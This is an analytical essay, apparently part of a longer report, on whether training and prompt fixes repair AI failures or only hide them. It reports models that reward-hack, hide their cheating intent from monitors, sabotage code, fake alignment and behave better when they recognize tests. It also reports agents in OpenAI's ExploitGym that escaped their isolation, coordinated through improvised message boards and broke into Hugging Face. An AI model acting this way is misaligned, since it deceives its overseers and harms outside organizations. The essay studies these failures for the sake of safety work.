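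It also requires the model to distinguish cheating that people will catch from cheating they won't. A model that can't do this reliably risks the penalty whenever it cheats, so enough punishment will make it cheat less everywhere. The word "cannot" in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* therefore seems too strong as a claim about every model. It is more plausible for capable agents that can often recognize a test.

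In at least one experiment, added training hid a failure instead of removing it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, penalized a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down the intention, which made the cheating harder to detect.

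The opposing view is that fixes can generalize. A commenter on the LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argued that the people who write patches know their system well enough to tell when to fix the model and how to write a "semi-general patch". Evidence on sycophancy partly supports this view. When Blank and colleagues reversed the preferences in their training data, their model almost completely stopped giving in to users, although the data contained hardly any examples of a user challenging a fact. If the visible and hidden forms of a fault come from one tendency, training against the visible form may weaken both.

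A second reply is that engineers routinely combine imperfect defenses, such as fire doors and sprinklers. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of failures will together miss only 1 percent if their misses are independent. If the same disguise gets past both, they could miss as many as 10 percent. Training a model against one check tends to produce the second case, because it leaves the failures that check missed, and a similar check will probably miss them too. Layers are therefore a good answer to the argument if they work in different ways and the developer keeps at least one of them out of training.

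### The model that learned to cheat

Anthropic's June 2024 study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* trained models on a series of easily gamed tasks and found that a few went on to tamper with their own reward. Retraining them to stop gaming the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. The tasks were artificial, though, and the tampering was rare.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more realistic test in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on coding tests, through either synthetic documents or hints in the system prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that were vulnerable to those cheats and came from Anthropic's production training.

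The model learned to cheat, as the researchers intended. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers had it work on the code for the study, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct.

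The researchers then gave the model safety training, as a developer normally would, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on agentic tests, where the model acts through tools instead of just talking. A team that tested only conversations would therefore have concluded that the model was fixed.

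Three other measures worked: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has since adopted in training Claude. The success of the more varied training is good evidence that added training can be more than a patch if its examples cover the situations where the model will work.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that an unwanted behavior is acceptable, or even asking for it, and then leaving out that instruction when people use the model. The usual explanation for why this can help is that the model has learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with being untrustworthy in general, so rewarding forbidden cheating also strengthens other untrustworthy traits. If the prompt permits the cheating, the model is only following instructions, and rewarding it is less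 likely to strengthen those other traits.

Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation in Anthropic's study reduced the spread of cheating into other misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent. That is valuable, but the inoculated model still cheated on its coding tasks, so someone who wants working code still has to repair the tests.

The technique can also reduce the unwanted behavior itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on examples in which every program cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. They also trained a model on math conversations in which the user was always right and the model always praised them. The model then agreed with wrong answers too, but did so less if it had been told during training to "behave as if" the user's solution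 was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. A developer using this method therefore has to know the fault in advance and test several wordings. Inoculation also made two of the six models they checked more willing to misbehave when asked.

Independent attempts to repeat Anthropic's result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built a training environment from 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, five times under each condition. Misalignment rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, the cheating models scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes in the environment also prevented the problem. But they note that a group at the UK AI Security Institute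 found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it tested.

Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model before the risky training. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this idea, defending it in debates, keeping to it under hostile questioning and judging its own cheating more favorably. Yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than cheating models that had not been inoculated, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on Jose and Stastny's scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Asking the model what it believed would not have revealed that the fix had failed.

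Intervening earlier has worked better elsewhere. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that first training a model to mark off several kinds of unsafe behavior cut its misalignment rate from 0.49 to 0.21 when it was later trained on risky advice. The reduction is useful, but the model still gave a lot of bad advice, and an ordinary inoculation prompt did better on the same test.

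### Fixes that leave a trigger behind

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether popular fixes remove emergent misalignment or only restrict it to certain situations. Most of their experiments began with examples of insecure code, which can make a model broadly misaligned.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 22.3 percent when the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code. The answers covered many topics, but their format resembled the insecure code in the training data.

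They also tried training the model on insecure code first and then on good conversations, as a developer repairing a known fault might. After 10,000 good examples, the model still gave about ten times as many misaligned answers in the coding format as it did to the standard questions. But the rate was only 0.41 percent, so the fix worked quite well for most purposes.

Inoculation left the most dramatic trigger for unwanted behavior. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 trained on one dataset identified as Adolf Hitler 31 percent of the time. The researchers inoculated against this with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when given the inoculation prompt. Some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character, apparently because the wording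 was similar.

These results probably overstate the problem for Anthropic's version. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised training on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, with written reasoning. Both differences seem to help. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. In a test on another model, including the reasoning reduced misalignment from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Researchers are also working on ways to remove the trigger. One method, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), restores the inoculation prompt after training and teaches the model to answer as it would without it.

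Repairing the tasks and data avoids the trigger problem, because the model never gets the reward for cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives an example from Xiaomi, whose model was supposed to fix software from a bug report but sometimes found the published fix and copied it, which passed the tests. The developers set up the training environments to deal with such leaks, used adversarial tests to look for more, and audited the model's work throughout training. They also trained it on examples in which a model starts to cheat in its reasoning and then openly corrects itself.

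Developers can't easily rule out a few bad examples in their training data, though. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that if as little as 1 percent of a model's training examples contained reward hacking, the behavior could resurface in later reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of tasks. A developer who fixes the rewards but reuses old model answers as training examples may therefore bring the fault back, much as OpenAI thinks happened with the goblins.

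Closing the loopholes is the best first choice for a model that cheats. Inoculation makes sense as a second layer, for loopholes that nobody has found yet or that are impractical to close, and varied safety training makes sense as a third.

### Ten failures and an automated repair shop

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that training a model against known faults worked well on tests that the trainer never saw. They studied ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. We would expect worse results if patching mostly hid failures.

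The researchers were AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each fault at a time, for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, and used the score to plan the next attempt. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and the evaluation disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

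The scoring discouraged narrow fixes. For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark results, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero.

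On all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better on almost every fault in audits where another AI questions the model over several turns. They beat the best proposals from 28 human researchers on the seven faults the researchers had submitted ideas for, although the researchers had only one attempt and the agents had many.

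This is strong evidence against the idea that extra training can only move a fault elsewhere. But when the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, as the "nearest unblocked" argument implies. The variety of the failing cases seems to matter a lot, as it did with Anthropic's safety training.

These tests can distinguish a general change in behavior from a trick learned for one benchmark, but they are less able to distinguish a repair from suppression, because the agents were not looking for causes. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, regardless of what had made it sycophantic. Nobody deliberately tested the models in settings that resembled the source of the fault, where Dubiński and colleagues found most of the fault that remained. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not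 check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and a production model would usually undergo more of that training.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. They rejected any dataset that made the model more likely to recognize a test, because a model that had learned to behave well during audits could otherwise have seemed repaired. The best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on the ten faults to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

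The automated researchers also needed some oversight. They produced 1,601 methods, and Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of them for cheating, none of which became a reported result. Most of these cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer.

### When the prompt is the cause

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest case in which editing a prompt was the right kind of fix. Grok answers users' posts on the social network X, and xAI or its staff blamed its instructions for three incidents of misbehavior in 2025.

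| 2025 | What happened | Stated cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee changed the prompt without approval | Reversed the change |
| May | Grok raised "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects | Someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt, bypassing review | Promised to publish the prompts, tighten review and monitor answers around the clock |
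| July | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | An update brought in old instructions, which were active for 16 hours | Removed the old code and restructured the system |

If xAI's explanations are correct, retraining Grok would have been the symptom patch, because it would have left the bad instructions in place for the next model. It would also have taken far longer than deleting them. Deleting the instructions removed the immediate cause each time, but another bad instruction got through a few months later. The recurring fault was in change control, the process by which a company decides who may alter a live system and what they must check first.

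xAI's promises in May addressed unauthorized edits. They would have done less about the July failure, which xAI attributed to an update rather than a rogue employee. Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person can tell what the new instructions will do. To find out, xAI could have tested every change on a large sample of real posts, including extremist ones, and released it to a small share of users first. Automatically restoring the old prompt when harmful answers increased might also have ended the July failure in less than 16 hours.

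xAI said that the July fault was independent of the underlying language model, but there is some reason to doubt that the instructions were the whole cause. Among the lines it blamed was one telling Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending politically correct people. Dubiński and colleagues happened to use almost identical wording as one of their test prompts. It did not make ordinary GPT-4.1 misaligned, but it produced especially high rates of misalignment in a version trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. Their questions were very different from the threads Grok was answering, so this says little about how xAI trained its model. It does mean that the same sentence can be safe in one model and dangerous in another. xAI could test its explanation by giving the July instructions and the same threads to several models. If only Grok produced the antisemitic answers,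 deleting the instructions would have left part of the cause in the model.

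## Checking that a fix worked: sycophancy tests and the tuning of measures

After any fix, someone has to check that it worked. The obvious check is to rerun the test that exposed the failure, but a better score is evidence that the fix worked only if the test still measures what it did before.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target. The measure was useful because it usually moved together with something people cared about, but once it is a target, they find ways to improve it without improving that thing. After an AI failure, this can happen when a developer trains on the test, redefines failure, or judges its staff by how fast they close reports.

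A developer who trains on a test's cases or scoring method invites reward hacking. HealthBench, for example, grades answers to medical questions against a checklist, so a longer answer has more chances to score, even if nobody padded it deliberately. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of that release. On the version of HealthBench for clinicians, the adjustment reduces GPT-5.1 Instant's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant from 6.6 points to 4.7.

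Judging staff by speed can reward fixes that don't last. Suppose one team answers every complaint with an edit to the prompt and closes it within a day, but half of the complaints come back within a month. Another team takes two weeks to find the cause, and hardly any come back. If managers count closed tickets or average days to closure, the first team looks much better, and each returning complaint gives it another ticket to close quickly. Marshall created a similar incentive in December 1985 when it asked Thiokol to close its old O-ring problems. Managers could instead count how many closed problems return within, say, three months, provided someone is still looking for them.

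### How cracked turbine blades stopped counting as failures

The Shuttle's main engines are the clearest example of redefinition, because Feynman recorded each step. Turbine blades in the engines' high-pressure fuel pumps kept cracking. NASA seems to have started with a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which required two sample engines to run for twice the certified time without failure and counted a cracked blade as a failure. Because NASA kept replacing parts of its engines, it began applying the rule to components instead of whole engines.

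Inspectors found the earliest cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Feynman thought the rule was meant to limit running time to half that of the shortest-lived sample, or about 690 seconds. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. It called this conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that is 1,900. But two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. The earliest cracks may also have formed before 1,375 seconds, since inspectors had last seen the blades intact at 1,100, and some later tests produced cracks by 1,150.

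NASA counted only a completely fractured blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. It argued that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights and replace the blades. This made cracking a maintenance problem, much as foam damage became a "turnaround" issue.

Feynman accepted that this might be true. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, none of which had broken off. But he objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grew that slowly. He also mentioned what may have been a real repair, a new blade shape with a treated and insulated surface, which had not cracked so far.

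A reviewer can expose a redefinition by scoring the old and new results under both definitions. Sometimes the new definition is better. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score on a test for hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Correcting for this is sensible, but a comparison with earlier models is fair only if OpenAI rescored their translations too.

### What OpenAI measured after April 2025

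OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than post-training does. OpenAI therefore changed the post-training for GPT-5, which it released that August. It graded the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the grade as a reward signal.

OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that might provoke a sycophantic answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic responses 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

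These results are encouraging, particularly because the fast model's 64 percent improvement on the fixed test is close to its improvement in real use. But OpenAI had trained the model on a sycophancy grade, and it did not say whether the tests used a different grader. If they used the same one, training would not have penalized any flattery the grader missed, and neither test would have counted it. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on LessWrong, raises the concern that training against obvious sycophancy will eventually produce sycophancy that users don't notice, though it describes subtler flattery as a large improvement for now.

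An outside audit supports OpenAI's claim. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations between simulated users and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, in 14 scenarios. In ChatGPT, the average intensity of sycophancy fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5. Through the API, the interface that software developers use, it fell from 1.98 to 0.77. GPT-5 was therefore very probably less sycophantic. However, the auditors mostly looked for overt praise, so their result does not resolve the worry about subtler flattery.

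OpenAI later tested for behaviors related to sycophancy. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it reported that an update had reduced undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. By the release of GPT-5.1 in November, it had added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users showing signs of delusions or mania. According to *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, the company reported that the new model did worse on both.

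The next improvement was to simulate whole conversations. For the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI used simulated users who reacted to what the model said. GPT-5.3 Instant handled self-harm worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on both the old and new types of test, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during its online experiments and promised to investigate the disparity. Two months later, GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as GPT-5.3 Instant in the simulated conversations.

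For these conversations, OpenAI reports the share of individual messages that comply with its policies, which can make the conversations look safer than they are. If 99 percent of messages comply and violations are independent, a conversation with 25 replies has a 22 percent chance (1 − 0.99^25) of containing at least one violation.

These tests cover much more than OpenAI's tests did in April 2025. But neither of the 2026 Instant cards includes a sycophancy score, so outsiders can't tell from the cards whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted. OpenAI may still be running the sycophancy tests it promised after the GPT-4o update but not publishing the results.

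xAI did publish a score when its model got worse. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that sycophancy rose from 0.07 in Grok 4 to 0.19 and 0.23 in the two versions of Grok 4.1. These numbers are not comparable with OpenAI's, since the companies used different tests.

### What other researchers found

Most of the recent tests of sycophancy measure either whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects or whether it avoids telling users things they won't want to hear about themselves.

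*ELEPHANT* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, is the best-known test of the second kind. It measures social sycophancy, or protecting the user's self-image too much, for example by accepting a one-sided description of a quarrel. The paper compared eight models with people on two sets of requests for personal advice and found that the models used indirect language 87 percent of the time. It also found that preference datasets used in post-training implicitly rewarded social sycophancy.

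Klem and Peters used this test to find out whether a model's sycophancy depends on how people reach it. They took 1,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 1,000 quarrels told once from each side. They counted a model as sycophantic if it told both sides of a quarrel they were in the right. They sent all the posts and quarrels to four models through the API and through the ordinary consumer apps, and collected 57,000 responses.

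ChatGPT was sycophantic 63.6 percent of the time through the API and 81.6 percent in the app. Claude's rate was also higher in the app (63.8 percent, against 45.4 through the API), as was Gemini's (57.4 against 47.1). DeepSeek's was lower in the app (60.5 against 68.3), mostly because it sided with both parties to a quarrel much less often there. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the apps caused the differences, and they acknowledge that some of what they counted as sycophancy may have been ordinary politeness. But a review they cite found that 96 percent of 113 sycophancy studies had mainly used APIs, so most published figures may be wrong for the products people use.

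Conversation length matters too. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a mistaken user who never gave in and made a new argument every turn. They ran 100 conversations based on false claims and 100 based on stereotypes. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false claim or stereotype as true.

| Model | False claims, within 5 turns | False claims, within 25 | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 |
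|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes for five turns would have found no failures. Few users argue for 25 turns, so these figures overstate the problem in ordinary use, but the people who do argue that long may be the ones most attached to a false belief. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which makes its own result less reliable. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. The figures for false claims include a few questions, 2 to 8 per model, that the model got wrong from the start. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position when the model gave in.

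Models are sometimes less sycophantic in longer conversations. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared single and repeated pressure on five models that handle images as well as text. Two of them showed less sycophancy in their reasoning under repeated pressure, including Grok 4.2, where it fell by 26 percentage points. Developers therefore can't estimate the result for long conversations from short ones and have to test them separately.

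*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reducing sycophancy makes models colder, a side effect that most sycophancy tests miss. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages, and graded eight models for both sycophancy and coldness, such as ignoring a user's distress. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26 to 64 percent of the relevant scenarios, though the researchers had favored scenarios in which one of the models had failed in another run. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27.4 to 3.1 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 7.4 percent. But Astra's rate of cold responses rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent, and Gemini's from 5.5 to 41.8 percent.

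A third prompt, which asked for both honesty and warmth, reduced Astra's sycophancy to 8.2 percent without making it colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt by hand against their own grading rules, so they don't count its success as an independent result. They also ask developers not to train on their test, citing Goodhart's law.

### Whether the tests agree

Sycophancy was still common in the models of 2026 across these tests, but the results differ on which models are worst and even on whether a given change helps. OpenAI's models did comparatively well in the arguments run by Tang and colleagues and the scenarios of Pulipaka and colleagues, yet ChatGPT's app had the highest rate of social sycophancy in Klem and Peters's study, though the three groups tested different OpenAI models. Klem and Peters also note that Gemini had ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on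 SycEval, a test of whether models abandon correct answers, but as the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on open models at several points in their training. The table shows how much each score changed between the end of supervised training on examples and the final model.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
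| Gives up a correct answer (SycEval) | −10.8 points | +7.4 | −5.2 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinions | −0.1 | +13.9 | +8.7 |
| Protects the user's self-image (*ELEPHANT*) | −2.1 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

Tülu 3's later training made the model less sycophantic on the first test but more sycophantic on the second, so its developers would have reached opposite conclusions if they had run only one or the other. Either conclusion would be correct about what its test measured, which is a good reason to describe the behavior instead of reporting one number for "sycophancy".

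Similar tests can point to different causes. Blank and colleagues traced OLMo 3's habit of giving up correct answers mainly to preference training. Yang and colleagues, using different questions and a series of increasingly forceful objections, measured only a small rise at that stage, from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. They argue that models acquire most of their sycophancy earlier. Developers would repair different stages of training depending on which result they relied on.

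Studies of users show why the disagreement matters. Klem and Peters cite a 2026 study in *Science*, also by Cheng and colleagues, which found that models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. It also found that sycophantic AI weakened people's prosocial intentions and encouraged dependence. Yang and colleagues cite other work which found that sycophantic AI misled novices solving problems and made people more extreme and overconfident.

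### GPT-4o's return

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT. OpenAI's measurements that month showed that GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. Surge AI, which sells model evaluations, describes an immediate backlash from people who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 stiff. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and SQ Magazine attributes the return of the model selection menu to the outcry.

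OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer by adding phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that the company had not explained how praising users' messages differed from sycophancy. The two may differ, since some questions deserve praise, but a test that treats all such praise as harmless could miss a real increase in sycophancy. Klem and Peters cite a study in *Nature* which found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI therefore had good reason to check, and its claim would have been more convincing if it had published the results.

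OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The episode is strong evidence that users can put commercial pressure on a company to undo a fix, but weaker evidence that they wanted flattery, because some complained about coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues later showed that reducing sycophancy can make a model cold. A company that had measured both sycophancy and coldness from the start could have told which complaints to act on.

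### When the model recognizes the test

Penalizing visible signs of misbehavior can teach a model to hide them. A model may also behave better because it notices that it is being tested, even if nobody trained it to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental OpenAI training run. Such figures include only cases where the model shows signs of awareness, so the true rate could be higher.

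*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14 percent of samples. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere. The model deceived less in the kinds of test where it showed more awareness, which Apollo first saw as a hint of this. But within each kind of test, the samples with awareness were not consistently more honest than the rest, so Apollo stopped treating the pattern as clear evidence.

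A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly if the developer used similar tests in training. In September 2026 OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and acknowledged that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Other developers could easily disclose which of their tests they built after training. They can also compare test results with a sample of real conversations, which a model is less likely to process as a test.

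### Working through a check

Suppose a chatbot endorses users' reckless plans in 14 percent of conversations in the test that exposed the problem. After extra training, it does so in 5 percent. The developer then has someone who has not seen the training examples write 1,000 new conversations about different plans. The old model fails 14 percent of them and the new model fails 12 percent.

The training eliminated 64 percent of the failures on the known test and 14 percent on the new one. Running the old model on the new test is essential, because otherwise the gap might only mean that the new conversations were harder. Since the old model failed equally often on both tests, the likely explanation is that the training mostly taught the new model to handle conversations like the ones it had practiced on.

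Even that small improvement may be due to chance. With 1,000 conversations for each model, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points. The developer would need about 4,400 conversations for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true improvement of 2 points.

The new test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the developer tries 20 fixes, none of which has any effect, and keeps the one that scores best on the 1,000 new conversations. The scores will vary around the true rate of 14 percent with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the best of the 20 will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations lower, at about 12 percent. The developer should therefore choose a fix using one set of conversations and confirm it with another, and write new conversations if anyone trains a model on the existing ones.

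Before running any of this, the developer should write down what results would count as success. The full check might look like this:

| What the developer checks (invented numbers) | Old model | New model | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known test | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| New conversations | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| New conversations with 25 replies | 31% | 29% | 12% |
| Cold or dismissive responses | 2% | 6% | 3% |
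| Random sample of real conversations | 4% | 3.7% | 2% |

The fix passes only the first row, so the incident should stay open and any emergency patch should stay in place while the developer looks again for the cause.

The row for real conversations needs the largest sample because failures are rarer there. If the rate of a serious failure rises from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 2 in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain on average two failures instead of one, which can't be distinguished from chance. Finding no increase online is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also reports how many conversations it checked. The developer should draw the sample from the finished product, with its usual system prompt and memory, because Klem and Peters found large differences between the apps and the APIs.

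The developer should repeat the check at every later release and keep the same limits. OpenAI usually compares a new model with the one before it, so several small declines in a row can each pass. In one of its tests, which uses difficult prompts seeking sexual content involving minors, the share of acceptable answers fell from 0.924 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.908 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.845 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.810 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI described the last result as comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant's because the difference was not statistically significant.

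Over the whole series, however, the failure rate rose from 7.6 to 19 percent. OpenAI chose these prompts because its models handled them badly, so the rates in ordinary use are much lower. Without knowing the number of prompts, it is also hard to tell how much of the rise is due to chance. But a reviewer who looked only at the latest comparison would have missed the rise.

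## Judging a run of incidents: AI agents acting outside their tests in 2026

Reviewers can miss a gradual decline if they compare each release only with the last one, or a pattern if they explain incidents one at a time. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the limits of their tests and gained access to other organizations' computers. Both companies stopped some of their work and published accounts of what went wrong, so outsiders can examine whether the companies were learning from these failures or getting used to them.

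### Four questions about the whole series

Four features of the record are more useful for judging this than the incident count, because a company that looks harder will find more incidents.

| Question | Sign of learning | Sign of normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Did the threshold for alarm move? | Staff stop work over events they would once have let pass | Staff let pass events that would once have stopped work, without new evidence of safety |
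| Did a closed cause come back? | Later failures have new causes | The same cause produces another failure after someone closed the report |
| Did exposure continue during the inquiry? | The risky activity waits for an answer | The activity continues, or restarts on a partial answer |
| Did the organization add stops or waive them? | New conditions can halt the work, and sometimes do | The organization suspends or reinterprets the conditions it had |

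The Shuttle program did badly on all four. NASA treated every bipod foam loss it knew about as an anomaly until 2002, when it declined to classify one that way. Foam kept falling after reviewers closed the reports, and two more missions flew while engineers were still assigned to find the cause. In the O-ring case, Mulloy waived the launch constraint for six flights in a row.

A reviewer should put a date on each answer, because an organization can do badly for months and then change.

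### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities, with its product safeguards switched off so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, they got around both limits and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

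OpenAI had received several warnings by then.

| 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not described a response |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
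| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, removed credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | | Restarted the cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 19–20 | Another alert, which staff connected to the Hugging Face attack | Stopped ExploitGym and informed Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

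The June 27 decision is the closest parallel to NASA's first acceptance of O-ring damage, which Vaughan considered important. Responders knew that agents were doing something the test did not allow, and they let the run continue. But NASA's engineers analyzed the damage and agreed on how much was acceptable, and OpenAI has not described any such analysis. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen an agent using it in May. This looks more like structural secrecy than a shared belief that the behavior was safe.

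The July 5 repair was a symptom patch. It closed a real security hole but did not remove the agents' reasons for looking for a way out. Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight UTC on July 8. The rebuild had also erased the message board, and agents soon created another.

Continuing to operate with a known fault is in one respect riskier for an AI developer than it was for NASA, because training a model while it can get away with misbehavior may strengthen that misbehavior. Flying with eroded O-rings did not make the next set more likely to erode. OpenAI trained the research model while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that serious forms of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had become more common during a training run that contributed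 to that model. The question "Did exposure continue?" therefore has to cover training as well as tests and products.

OpenAI handled another case better. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff had told it to post some results only on Slack, but it got past a restriction on outside access and published them on GitHub. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned this and other failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions and added a monitor that could pause a session. When staff replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI then restored limited access.

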